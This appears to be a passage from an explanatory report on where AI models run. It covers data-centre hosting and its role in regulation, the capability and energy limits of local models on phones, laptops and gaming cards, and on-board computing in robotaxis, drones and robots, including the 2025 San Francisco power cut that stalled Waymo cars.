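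Closed models can also run on a customer's isolated servers. In August 2025, Google made its Gemini models generally available on Google Distributed Cloud, equipment that an organisation can install in its own building without a connection to the internet or to Google. The system uses confidential computing, a hardware feature that keeps data encrypted or inaccessible while the machine processes it. This protects the customer's prompts from the machine's administrators and Google's weights from the customer. The customer can use the model but cannot read or alter the weights, or move them to other equipment.

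OpenAI has made at least one similar exception. In January 2025, it agreed to install a reasoning model for American nuclear weapons researchers on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. So developers will let model weights leave their own data centres when they trust the customer and its security. Both arrangements still need a data centre, since Venado fills one by itself.

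An isolated installation can keep running during a cable failure or a political dispute, but it loses many of the safety advantages of hosting. The developer can't watch for misuse across many customers or improve a classifier quickly, and someone has to carry each new version into the building. The developer therefore has to choose its customers carefully, and can more easily approve a weapons laboratory with armed guards than an unknown start-up.

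### Data centres as a place to regulate

Regulators can use the same concentration, because the largest training runs are difficult to hide. A run of 10^26 operations, about 40 times the size of the Marin run, would need about 29,000 H100s working at 40% of their peak speed to finish in 100 days. Each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so the site needs 40 megawatts, as much as more than 30,000 American homes. Its owner has to obtain a power connection and buy chips from one of a few designers, nearly all of which depend on TSMC to make them. An inspector can count the chips and read the electricity meter without understanding the model.

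Compute is also a number officials can use before anyone knows what a model can do. A developer can calculate the size of a training run from the number of chips and how long it plans to use them, but no one can test a model for dangerous skills until it exists. A compute threshold is therefore an easy way to decide who has to report to the government.

Its weakness is that the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that rate held, an ability that first took 10^26 operations would take about 4.4 × 10^24 three years later. The same 100-day run would then need about 1,300 chips, which could fit in an ordinary commercial data centre alongside other customers' machines.

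Other changes weaken thresholds further. Distillation lets a small training run reproduce abilities from a much larger one. Some models improve their answers by doing more computation for each question, which a count of training operations does not include. Decoupled DiLoCo and similar methods can spread a run over several sites, which could have avoided a reporting rule in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The rule covered large computing clusters only if the machines were in a single data centre. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before large companies had much reason to exploit the gap.

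A threshold that catches the largest models can still give officials early warning of new abilities, which usually appear in those models first. It can't stop others from getting the same abilities a few years later. Lowering the threshold each year would catch more and more small developers, and eventually some universities and hobbyists.

### What the rules assume about where a model runs

Current laws don't require a model to run in a data centre, but some of their remedies work much better if it does. The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that offer models in the EU, wherever their servers are. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer then has to assess and reduce serious risks and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against intruders. The European Commission can change the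 threshold, and it can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The developer of a hosted model can do this in an afternoon, but the developer of an open-weight model can only delete the download page, and people who already have copies can keep running them.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that someone who adapts a model becomes responsible for it once the adaptation uses a third as much computation as went into the original. The overnight LoRA job on a desktop used less than a millionth as much, so it falls far below that threshold, even if it was done to remove the model's refusals.

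California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The largest of these developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and how they protect unreleased weights from theft. The law does not require developers to be able to switch a model off after release. A broader Californian bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required that ability, but only for copies still under the developer's control.

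China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They suit an app or website with a known operator better than a model file on someone's laptop. The Fable directive depended even more on central hosting, because it could work only if a company controlled which users had access to the model. Anthropic could block all users, but it couldn't tell which of them were foreigners.

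## What can already run on a phone, a laptop or a desktop computer?

An export-control order can't switch off a model that is already on someone's laptop, but how useful that is depends on how good the model is. A phone can now transcribe speech and summarise messages without a connection, and a gaming computer or an expensive laptop can run a model that answers most everyday questions well. All of these machines struggle with long tasks that require a model to read many documents and take dozens of steps.

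### What fits in each device

The first limit is memory, because a device has to hold the weights and the KV cache alongside its operating system and apps. Alderson, a software developer who blogs about AI, estimates that the system and apps need at least 4 GB on a phone and 8 GB on a laptop. A standard iPhone 17 has 8 GB in total and the Pro version has 12 GB. New laptops most often have 16 GB.

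| Device | Memory | A model that fits | Size of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard phone | 8 GB | Apple's AFM 3 Core, 3 billion parameters | About 2 GB |
| Ordinary laptop | 16 GB | Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, 8 billion | About 5 GB |
| Desktop with a top gaming card | 32 GB on the card | Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B, 27 billion | 15 GB |
| Most expensive MacBook Pro | 128 GB | DeepSeek V4 Flash, 284 billion | 81 GB |
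| Largest Mac Studio | 512 GB | Mistral Large 4 at 2 bits, 1.05 trillion | 302–378 GB |

The entries for the gaming card and the MacBook Pro come from *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), which compared open-weight models in May 2026. Better models may have appeared since. Qwen3-8B dates from 2025.

The same article tracks the best open-weight model that would run on Apple's most expensive laptop. Its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026, while the laptop's maximum memory stayed at 128 GB. The improvement is large, but the article overstates it by calling it a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, since a score of 40 doesn't mean twice the intelligence of a score of 20.

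Much of the improvement came from mixture-of-experts models. Until August 2025, the best models for the laptop were dense models with about 70 billion parameters, which generated 8 to 12 tokens a second. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion for each token, so a similar laptop runs it at 40 to 60 tokens a second. Better training then raised the scores of small dense models. Qwen3.6 27B scores 46, one point less than DeepSeek V4 Flash, but takes up less than a fifth of the memory.

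Those scores are for the full-precision versions that companies host. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* estimates that compressing a dense model to 4 bits lowers its score by one to three points, and that the roughly 2-bit version of DeepSeek V4 Flash loses slightly more. On a laptop, the smaller model may therefore be just as good. It also fits on a gaming graphics card, which can read its weights two or three times as fast as the laptop.

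Models at the next size up need several machines or heavy compression. Cheema (2026) estimates in *Frontier AI at Home* that running the uncompressed GLM-5.1, a Chinese open-weight model with 754 billion parameters, takes about $40,000 worth of Mac Studios and produces about 20 tokens a second. He also says that the 512 GB Mac Studio had recently become unavailable, leaving 256 GB as the largest version on sale. Cheema works for EXO, which makes software for combining home computers into one system, so he has a commercial reason to recommend this setup. He recommends it mainly to people who want to experiment, and still uses Claude Opus and other cloud services himself.

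### Why phones are harder

On a standard phone, a 3-billion-parameter model leaves only about 2 GB free for its KV cache. According to Alderson, both Apple and Google limit the models on their phones to about 4,000 tokens of text at a time, or roughly 3,000 words. That is enough to summarise an article or tidy up a message, but too little for an assistant that searches someone's email and calendar, because the instructions for using those apps could use up the whole limit.

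Alderson thinks a useful assistant needs at least 7 billion parameters and a context of 32,000 tokens, which he estimates would take close to 16 GB of memory. He calls this estimate a great simplification, and it looks high. With the dimensions of Llama 3 8B, the weights would take about 5 GB and the cache for the context 4.2 GB. But even this total of about 9 GB is more than a phone with 12 GB of memory has available.

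Phones are also slow. The best measurements come from *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford-led study. The researchers ran Qwen3-4B at 4 bits on an iPhone 16 Pro, which reads 60 GB a second from memory, and on a Mac Studio with Apple's M4 Max chip, which reads 546 GB a second. The phone took 37 seconds per question and the Mac 3.5 seconds. The phone also got fewer answers right, 38.0% compared with 44.5%, which the researchers attribute to cruder compression and limited memory.

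During those 37 seconds the phone's chip drew 9.5 watts, so each answer used about a tenth of a watt-hour. Cheema puts a phone battery at 10 to 15 watt-hours. If the phone did nothing else, a full charge would cover 100 to 150 answers, or not much more than an hour of continuous work. Someone who asks a few questions a day would hardly notice the drain, but an assistant that worked in the background all day would empty the battery before noon.

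It would also overheat the phone. Alderson says that phones slow down when they run a model for long, which slows the model further. In experiments that Cheema's team ran about 18 months before his talk, a phone became too hot for him to hold. Both accounts are anecdotal, with no published temperatures, but they fit the measured power, because a phone has no fan and can't shed 10 watts for long without getting uncomfortably warm.

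### A million questions on local models

The phone test was a small part of the Stanford study. Saad-Falcon and colleagues wanted to know how often a local model could answer the questions people now send to data centres. They collected 500,000 real messages to ChatGPT, 500,000 reasoning questions in subjects such as mathematics and physics, and 38,500 questions from two harder exams, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. They tested more than 20 models on eight kinds of chip, from workstation cards to data-centre hardware. They counted a model as local if it used at most 20 billion parameters per token.

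For the reasoning questions and exams, the researchers compared each answer with a known solution. Chat requests have no correct answer to check against, so they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compare the local model's reply with one from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. They counted a win or a tie for the local model as a success.

| Year | Best local model | Chip | Success rate | Average power |
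|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral-8x7B | Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 293 W |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 271 W |
| 2025 | gpt-oss-120B | Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 171 W |

The last column follows from the study's main measure, intelligence per watt, which is the success rate divided by the average power. This measure rose 5.3-fold in two years because the success rate tripled and the average power fell by a factor of 1.7.

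Reproducing the 2025 result takes an unusual computer, because the weights of gpt-oss-120B take up 63 GB. The Mac in the study had 128 GB of memory. Smaller models come fairly close, though. In the same study, gpt-oss-20B, which takes up about 11 GB at 4 bits, averaged 66.7%. Qwen3-8B, which fits on an ordinary laptop, averaged 58.3%, and Qwen3-4B, which is small enough for a phone, got about half the questions right when run on a workstation.

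On a device with limited memory, it is better to run a compressed large model than a small one at full precision. Compressing Qwen3-14B from 16 bits to 4 bits lowered its SuperGPQA score from 54.5% to 49.0% and cut its energy use by more than two-thirds. Qwen3-4B scored 48.5% at 16 bits, and its weights take up slightly more memory than those of the compressed 14B model.

### Where the 88.7% comes from

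The study's best-known result is that local models can handle 88.7% of the questions, though no single model did so. Saad-Falcon and colleagues assumed that a perfect selector sent each question to the local model that would answer it best, so a question counted as solved if any of the models got it right.

With more than 20 models, that rule is generous. Each MMLU-Pro question has ten possible answers, so if 20 models all guessed at random, at least one would be right on 88% of questions (1 − 0.9^20). The real models do much better than guessing and often make the same mistakes, so luck explains much less of their result than that figure suggests. But nobody could build the perfect selector without knowing the answers in advance.

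The comparison with closed models has a related problem. With perfect selection, local models scored 88.3% on the reasoning questions, ahead of 82.9% for the closed models. The researchers attribute this to the larger number of local models, since there were only three closed ones to choose from. But GPT-5 also scored 82.9% by itself, and the closed models' scores on the two exams match those of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The closed models therefore seem to have gained nothing from selection.

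Another table in the study gives a much lower result for the reasoning questions. Local models solved only 63.0% of them, and about 41% of those in architecture and engineering. This table probably covers fewer models, because its results for reasoning and chat (98.4%) average 80.7%. That is also the share of questions that local models handle in the study's routing simulation, which used only four local models.

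The chat scores are even harder to interpret. GPT-5 won or tied 81.9% of the chat comparisons, and gpt-oss-120B won or tied 89.2%. Probably either the chat messages were too easy to separate good models or the judge preferred a certain style of answer, because few people who have used both would conclude that the local model is better. Nearly half of the messages concerned the arts, design, sport, entertainment or media. The researchers also left out messages in languages other than English and those longer than 32,000 characters, and they tested only the first reply in a conversation.

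The 71.3% figure for a single model is therefore a better guide to what a person would get from a very good laptop, but it still comes from short questions, which suit a local model best.

### Energy per answer

When each machine served one user, data-centre chips used electricity more efficiently. For the same models, Nvidia's B200 gave 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt as the M4 Max, and 1.6 to 2.3 times as much per joule. SambaNova's SN40L gave up to 1.8 times as much per watt and 6.5 to 7.4 times as much per joule.

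Watts measure how fast a machine uses energy, while joules measure the total it uses to finish a task. A slow machine can therefore score very well on accuracy per watt. Running Qwen3-4B, the iPhone had seven times the Mac's accuracy per watt but only twice its accuracy per joule, because it took ten times as long. Accuracy per watt is useful for judging heat, but joules are the right unit for the electricity bill or the battery.

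A data centre would normally use a B200 to serve many users at once. When the researchers gave the chip 64 questions at a time, so that they shared each reading of the weights, its accuracy per joule rose by a further factor of 11 to 20. That makes the B200 28 times as efficient as the Mac for Qwen3-8B and 31 times for gpt-oss-120B. The measurements leave out cooling and the rest of the server, which might double the data centre's consumption, but the B200 would still be much more efficient.

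A single user can sometimes fill a small batch. Cheema suggests giving several agents parts of the same job, or having the model write ten answers and keep the best. This uses the hardware better, although the extra answers are only worth the energy if they improve the result.

### Tasks with many steps

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also ran a small test of agents, comparing a Mac that has 128 GB of memory with a server that has eight Nvidia H100s. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which require web searches and other tools, and 80 tasks from TerminalBench, which an agent carries out by typing commands.

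| Test and model | Success: Mac / server | Seconds: Mac / server | Kilojoules: Mac / server |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, MiniMax-M2.5 | 14.2% / 16.4% | 51.6 / 4.7 | 15.7 / 7.3 |
| GAIA, Qwen3-30B | 6.4% / 8.6% | 13.4 / 1.2 | 3.3 / 1.0 |
| TerminalBench, MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.5% / 39.7% | 22.3 / 2.0 | 6.6 / 2.3 |
| TerminalBench, gpt-oss-120B | 28.2% / 30.4% | 31.5 / 3.0 | 8.4 / 3.1 |

The Mac ran compressed versions of the models and scored about two points lower each time, a difference of fewer than two of the 80 tasks and well within the margin of error. It took about 11 times as long, and the server achieved 2.5 to 4.4 times as much accuracy per joule. The study's text gives somewhat different ranges, which don't match its table. The times are surprisingly short for work with many steps and may cover only part of each task.

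These results suggest that compression does little harm to an agent. They don't show how far a local agent lags behind the best closed models, because every model in the test has open weights. The slowness would matter in practice, since an agent that takes five minutes to fix a program on a server would take nearly an hour on the Mac.

Text also accumulates as an agent works, which slows the model down. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that the MacBook Pro loses 30 to 50% of its speed once the text passes about 10,000 tokens. In Alderson's more extreme example, a 304-watt desktop graphics card running an 8-billion-parameter model drops from 100 tokens a second to fewer than 10 at 16,000 tokens, once the time to read the prompt is included.

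### Months behind, or years?

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single RTX 5090, an Nvidia gaming card then costing under $2,500, could run models as good as the world's best from six to twelve months earlier. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the estimates, the lag was six months on the Artificial Analysis index, seven on MMLU-Pro and the science exam GPQA Diamond, and twelve on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The South Korean model EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, one point less than OpenAI's o1 had scored the previous December.

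In July 2026, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, claimed that the models personal hardware can run are years behind the frontier. The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because what personal hardware can run depends on the device and the task.

Epoch AI chose one of the best gaming cards available, and most people have nothing comparable. Its data also include Hunyuan-4B, a model from the Chinese company Tencent that is small enough for a phone. In August 2025, Hunyuan-4B scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, about the same as OpenAI's o1-mini 11 months earlier. On MMLU-Pro, however, it scored 52%, barely more than Anthropic's Claude 2.1, which was almost 21 months old. Hunyuan-4B was therefore between about one and nearly two years behind, depending on the exam. These gaps don't account for the phone's slowness or its limit on the length of text.

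Part of the difference between the exams may come from how developers train small models. Epoch AI warns that small open-weight models are more likely to be tuned for particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer than Epoch measured. Exam questions are also short, so the scores don't reflect the difficulty of running a long programming task on a 32 GB card, where the KV cache and the weights have to share the memory.

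The estimate is also more than a year old. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists the organisation's work up to late October 2026, has no newer figure for gaming cards. For open-weight models of any size, Epoch AI found that the best have been four months behind closed models on average since January 2026 on an index of general capability, a gap similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer on some tasks, at six to seven months for hacking skills and about seven for working out furniture assembly from photographs.

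An independent calculation in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives a similar result. GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model, scored 51 on Artificial Analysis, matching the score GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5, the best closed model at the time, scored 60.

These figures don't describe personal hardware. Models in the GLM family are more than ten times too large for a gaming card, so its owner has to wait until a much smaller model is as good. Even *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026), written by an enthusiast, forecasts that it will be roughly 18 months before one RTX 5090 can run a model as good as GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 reached that level 3.4 months after the first closed model did, so the gaming card would reach it at least 21 months after that closed model.

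Between October 2025 and May 2026, the best score on the 128 GB MacBook Pro rose from 33 to 47, a faster gain than in the year before. But memory became scarce over the same period. Although Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that the memory of local chips had grown 126-fold since 2012, Alderson reports that memory prices have since risen by more than 300%, and thinks manufacturers are more likely to cut memory than add it.

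For short questions on a top gaming card, a lag of about a year is a reasonable estimate, though it rests on old data. It's fair to say that phones lag by years, and ordinary laptops probably do too. Any personal machine may also lag by years on long agent tasks, but we can't tell from exam scores.

### Sending only the hard questions away

A program called a router can give easy requests to a model on the device and send the rest to a data centre. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated this for 80.2 million questions, roughly a day's traffic for a large service. Four small models on M4 Max machines shared the work with Qwen3-235B, which ran on Nvidia H200 chips in batches of 16. They calculated the savings relative to sending every question to the large model.

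| Router | Energy saved | Computation saved | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80.4% | 77.3% | 73.8% |
| Right 80% of the time | 64.3% | 61.8% | 59.0% |
| Right 60% of the time | 48.4% | 46.7% | 44.5% |

An accuracy of 80% is realistic, since the researchers cite earlier routers that achieved 70 to 85%. But mistakes in the simulation only reduce the savings, because every misjudged question goes to the large model. That is why the savings in the second row are four-fifths of those in the first. A real router would sometimes give a hard question to a small model, and the user would get a wrong answer.

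The reported energy savings also look too high. The perfect router moves 80.7% of the questions to local machines and saves 80.4% of the energy. If the remaining questions took an average amount of energy, the local machines would have answered four-fifths of the questions with 0.3% of the original total. Yet the study's results imply that the M4 Max used about 15,000 joules per question when running Qwen3-8B. The true saving must be smaller, unless the remaining, harder questions needed much less energy than the easy ones, which is unlikely.

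Saad-Falcon and colleagues say that most of the saving comes from using smaller models. A provider could put the same router and small models in its data centre, batch the questions and probably save more. The stronger reasons for running the easy questions locally are that the text stays on the device, the model works without a connection, and the user pays no fee for each request.

### How Apple divides the work

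Apple Intelligence, a set of features that Apple introduced with iOS 18 in 2024, already works this way. Apple has since described a third generation of the underlying models, which it built with Google. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* gives their release date as autumn 2026.

| Model | Where it runs | Examples of its work |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core, 3 billion parameters | The device | Everyday text, understanding images |
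| AFM 3 Core Advanced, 20 billion | Apple's most capable devices | Dictation, spoken replies |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Servers with Apple chips | Harder text and image requests |
| ADM 3 Cloud | Servers with Apple chips | Making and editing pictures |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Nvidia chips in Google's cloud | Complex reasoning, using tools |

The second model in the table has 20 billion parameters. At 4 bits each, they take up 10 GB, more working memory than a phone can spare. Apple therefore keeps them in flash memory, the storage that holds photos and apps, and copies only 1 to 4 billion into working memory at a time.

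An ordinary mixture of experts couldn't do this, because it picks new experts for every token and flash is too slow to supply them. If each token needed 1 GB of new weights and the flash delivered 3 GB a second, the phone would write three tokens a second. AFM 3 Core Advanced instead chooses a set of experts when it reads the prompt, keeps them for many tokens and occasionally picks again. It also keeps a large group of shared experts in working memory, which reduces the amount to copy. The drawback is that a set of experts that suits the start of an answer may suit the end less well.

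Apple reports that people preferred its new dictation, which uses only a billion active parameters, in 44.7% of comparisons with the old version, and preferred the old version in 17.6%. In text comparisons, they preferred the new 3-billion-parameter model 45.6% of the time and its 2025 predecessor 23.3%. TNW's *Apple’s real AI story isn’t Siri* points out that Apple ran these evaluations itself, on models that were still in testing. The evaluations also compare Apple's models only with earlier Apple products.

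For the most demanding requests, those involving agents and complex reasoning, an iPhone relies on the last model in the table, which runs in a Google data centre. Apple also trained the models in the cloud, on specialised AI chips, and *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* reports that it distilled them from Google's Gemini. Apple says it does not train them on users' private data or interactions.

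## Why do cars, robots and drones carry their own computers?

An iPhone can send a hard question to Google's data centre because its owner will wait a few seconds for the answer. A moving machine often can't wait that long. A car on a motorway covers 28 metres every second, and a robot may already have dropped a cup by the time a reply arrives. Manufacturers therefore build the computers that control movement into the machine and leave less urgent work to remote computers and people.

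### How far a car travels while it waits

At 100 km/h, a car travels 5.6 metres in 200 milliseconds, slightly more than the length of most cars. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds between a car and remote advisers in the United States, and 250 milliseconds for advisers abroad. A question and its answer therefore take 300 to 500 milliseconds in transit, during which a car at that speed travels 8 to 14 metres.

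Even with these delays, a fast remote computer could react sooner than a human driver, who often takes a second or more to respond to something unexpected. The bigger problem with driving a car from a data centre is that nobody can guarantee the delay. Half of all messages take longer than the median, and a tunnel or an overloaded mobile mast can cut the connection completely. If the connection drops for two seconds, a car moving at about 100 km/h travels 56 metres without instructions.

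The car couldn't just stop whenever it lost the signal, either. Braking hard from 100 km/h takes about four seconds and 55 metres, and the car has to keep steering in the meantime. Even a car that only had to stop safely would need on-board computers that could interpret sensor data about the road. Once a car has those, there is little reason to run the rest of its driving software in a data centre.

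### What a driverless car leaves to others

The table gives a rough division of the work in a robotaxi.

| Job | Where it happens | How long the car can manage without it |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the road, steering, braking | On board | Not at all |
| Advice about a confusing scene | Remote staff | Seconds or minutes, if it can wait safely |
| Bookings, map changes, news of road closures | The company's servers | Minutes to days |
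| Retraining the driving software | Data centre | Months |

Waymo doesn't publish how much power its on-board computers draw or how large their models are.

Remote staff have little direct control over Waymo's cars. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that Waymo told Senator Ed Markey it had never driven its cars remotely on American roads. Some of its American staff can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 miles an hour to clear a lane, but they had done so only in training.

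Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, sets a similar limit. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told Markey that if nobody answers a lorry's request for help, the lorry makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. Markey also asked how often the lorries request help, but Aurora replied only that it varies, so outsiders can't tell how much the lorries depend on people.

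### The San Francisco power cut

The power cut that overwhelmed Waymo's remote advisers on 20 December 2025 began with a fire at an electrical substation and affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) gave a detailed account to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of its regulators. The first traffic signals failed around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for about five hours. They treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But the software sometimes sends a remote adviser a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and the car waits for an answer to this kind of request. A backlog of requests began at about 5 p.m., and some cars stood still at junctions while they waited. Waymo suspended the service about an hour later and resumed it the next day.

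Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help under the regulator's rules. Waymo objects that this total includes stops for traffic jams and other ordinary causes. The car eventually drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops, and people had to move it after the others.

SFCTA, the county transportation authority, counts at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve, which fits Waymo's percentage. It also reports that robotaxis delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which had caused the power cut. Its claim that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled is probably a mistake, since that is nearly twice the number of cars and close to the number of stops.

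If all 829 cars had asked for help in the same minute, the roughly 70 advisers Waymo has on duty worldwide would have had about 12 requests each. On an ordinary day, the requests come at different times, so a small team can keep up.

Poor connections may have made things worse. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, but Waymo's explanation to the regulator mentions only the number of requests.

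One remedy is to have more people ready to help. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, calls for federal rules that require back-up remote staff. Waymo has instead tried to reduce how often its cars request help. It can now mark an area as having a blackout, so that cars there cross at dark signals with fewer checks. It has also set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests.

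Reducing requests is cheaper than keeping staff on standby for rare emergencies, but it works best when engineers have anticipated the emergency. After an earthquake, a car might face cracked roads, fallen cables and people directing traffic by hand, all without a mobile signal. Philip Koopman, a driverless-car expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told the same outlet that regulators should demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake.

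### Drones under jamming

In war, an enemy may cut the connection on purpose. Both sides in Ukraine use jammers, transmitters that drown out the radio link between a drone and its pilot or the satellite signals it uses to navigate. Sending the drone's camera images to a data centre wouldn't help, because that would need a radio link too. Armed forces therefore want drones with enough on-board software to keep flying and complete a task after losing contact.

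A small drone can carry only a light chip and battery, so it has to use much smaller models than a car can. On-board autonomy also makes the drone harder to control, because jamming that stops a pilot from steering it may also stop a commander from calling off an attack. Makers of civilian drones usually program them to respond more safely to a lost signal, by landing or returning to where they took off.

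### Robots and nearby servers

A robot arm in a factory can use an external computer more easily than a car can, because it may be bolted to the floor a few metres from a powerful server. Many of the newest robots run vision-language-action models, or VLAs, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. One widely used VLA, π0, has 2.7 billion parameters. A vision network with 0.4 billion parameters and a language model with 2 billion interpret the scene and the instruction, and a third network with 0.3 billion turns the result into movements.

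*How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) calculates how fast π0 could run on Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a chip designed to go inside a robot, and on the B100, a data-centre chip.

| Where the model runs | Time from image to movement | Decisions a second |
|---|---|---|
| On the robot (Thor) | 53 ms | 19 |
| Nearby B100, Wi-Fi 7 | 8 ms | 120 |
| Nearby B100, 5G | 28 ms | 36 |
| Nearby B100, 4G | 73 ms | 14 |
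| B100 in a distant data centre, 4G | 273 ms | 4 |

A cup that slips from the robot's grip falls just over a centimetre in 53 milliseconds and about 37 centimetres in 273 milliseconds. The B100 needs only about 3 milliseconds for the calculation, so nearly all the delay in the last row comes from the network.

These speeds are upper limits. When Jiang and colleagues checked their method against a real system on a gaming card, the system reached 73–83% of the calculated speed. At that rate, the Thor would make 14 to 16 decisions a second. The researchers work for Nvidia, which sells both chips. They left out cars and drones because those machines often have stronger reasons to run models on board.

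The nearby server's advantage grows with the size of the model. The Thor has 128 GB of memory but can read from it at only 270 GB a second, compared with 8,000 GB a second for the B100. With a model of 16.7 billion parameters, the Thor would make about two decisions a second and the B100 about 40. A model of 81 billion parameters wouldn't fit in the Thor's memory at 16 bits per weight, while the B100 could make almost ten decisions a second with it.

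A server can also divide its time among several robots. Ignoring network delays, one B100 could run π0 ten times a second for each of about 30 robots. A factory with good wiring therefore has reason to run its robots' models on a server in the building. This avoids most of the delay of using a distant data centre, but each robot still depends on a machine it doesn't carry.

A mobile robot has to carry its chip's power supply as well. Nvidia rates the Thor at up to 130 watts, nearly 14 times what the iPhone's chip drew in the Stanford tests. A large battery can supply that, but the chip leaves less energy for the motors.

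### How fast is fast enough?

Researchers disagree about how often a robot needs to make decisions. Jiang and colleagues consider ten decisions a second acceptable. *RoboECC* (2026) puts the minimum for real-time control above 30 a second and reports that unoptimised VLAs reach only three to five. *Efficient VLA Inference via Retrieval-Based Speculation and Hardware Acceleration* (2026) sets the target above 60 and finds that models that generate movements one token at a time are far too slow on a Thor.

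Part of the disagreement is about what to count. π0 plans 50 small movements at once, so the arm can keep moving smoothly while the model works on the next batch. But if someone moves the cup, the robot won't respond until it has processed a new image. This delay matters less for an arm that folds shirts than for one that catches a ball.

A better model design can save far more time than moving the model to a faster chip. Planning the same 50 movements one token at a time takes 700 steps for a two-armed robot. Jiang and colleagues put the time on a B100 at 328 milliseconds, about a hundred times as long as π0 takes.

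Some decisions don't have to be fast. *LocalNav* (2026) describes robots that search a building for an object and occasionally ask a model where to look next. The researchers sent 475 of these queries over the network to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the replies took 10.9 seconds on average. An older Nvidia robot chip could generate around 400 tokens with a local model in about the same time, though the researchers planned on only 200 because the robot also needed the chip for mapping and steering. A remote model may still give better advice, but it has no clear speed advantage for this job.

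### Splitting a model between robot and data centre

One compromise is to run the large, slow part of a vision-language-action (VLA) model remotely and the small, fast part on the robot. The first version of Google's robot model, described in *Gemini Robotics* (2025), worked this way. Its main network ran in the cloud and responded in under 160 milliseconds, while a smaller network on the robot produced the movements. The whole process took about 250 milliseconds.

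*RoboECC* calls this kind of split the main practical solution, but Jiang and colleagues find that it is often slower than running everything on the robot. In their version, the robot has to download the large network's KV cache before each decision. The download takes 258 milliseconds over 5G, nearly five times as long as the Thor needs to run the entire model.

*Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) avoids this problem by never making the robot wait. The robot combines the most recent plan it has received with its current camera image. During training, the researchers give the large network images that are out of date by random amounts and the small network the current image, so the small network learns to correct an old plan. This should handle ordinary delays well. But if the connection stays down,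 the robot may finish picking up the cup and have no new plan for what to do with it.

### A robot model that works without a network

In June 2025, Google released a version of its robot model that runs entirely on the robot. *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices* (Parada, 2025) compares it with the larger Gemini Robotics model and with the best earlier on-device model. The success rates below come from Google's charts, so some are approximate.

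| Test | Larger model | On-device model | Earlier on-device model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar scenes, instructions and movements | 60–75% | 52–74% | 11–36% |
| Seven new tasks, after fewer than 100 examples | 80% | 68% | 53% |

In Google's own tests, the on-device model came close and was far better than its predecessors. But in the second test it failed 32% of the time instead of 20%, so a supervisor would have had to step in 60% more often.

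It is harder to say how large the gap is now. Google released a second version in July 2026, but the charts in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) compare it only with the first. After training on a type of robot new to both, the second version succeeded 75.6% of the time and the first 33.3%. Google calls the new version competitive with larger models on tasks like those it was trained for, but says it does less well on unfamiliar tasks and on robots with many joints. Google says it is still open only to selected testers.

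The joints matter because the larger model can now control a whole humanoid, including hands that can each move in 22 ways. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) also describes a separate planning model, which developers can use through Google's online services. It breaks a job of several minutes into steps, sends instructions to the movement model, and checks whether each step worked. A robot with only the on-device model can work without a connection, but it lacks this help on longer jobs.

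### Learning from the whole fleet

Even machines that run their models on board usually get new models from a central developer. After the power cut in San Francisco, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) announced updates for the entire fleet, so cars in Phoenix could benefit too. Aurora records its remote-help sessions and reviews them to improve its product. Google trained its on-device robot model on its own data-centre chips, and customers can adapt it to a new robot with fewer than 200 examples.

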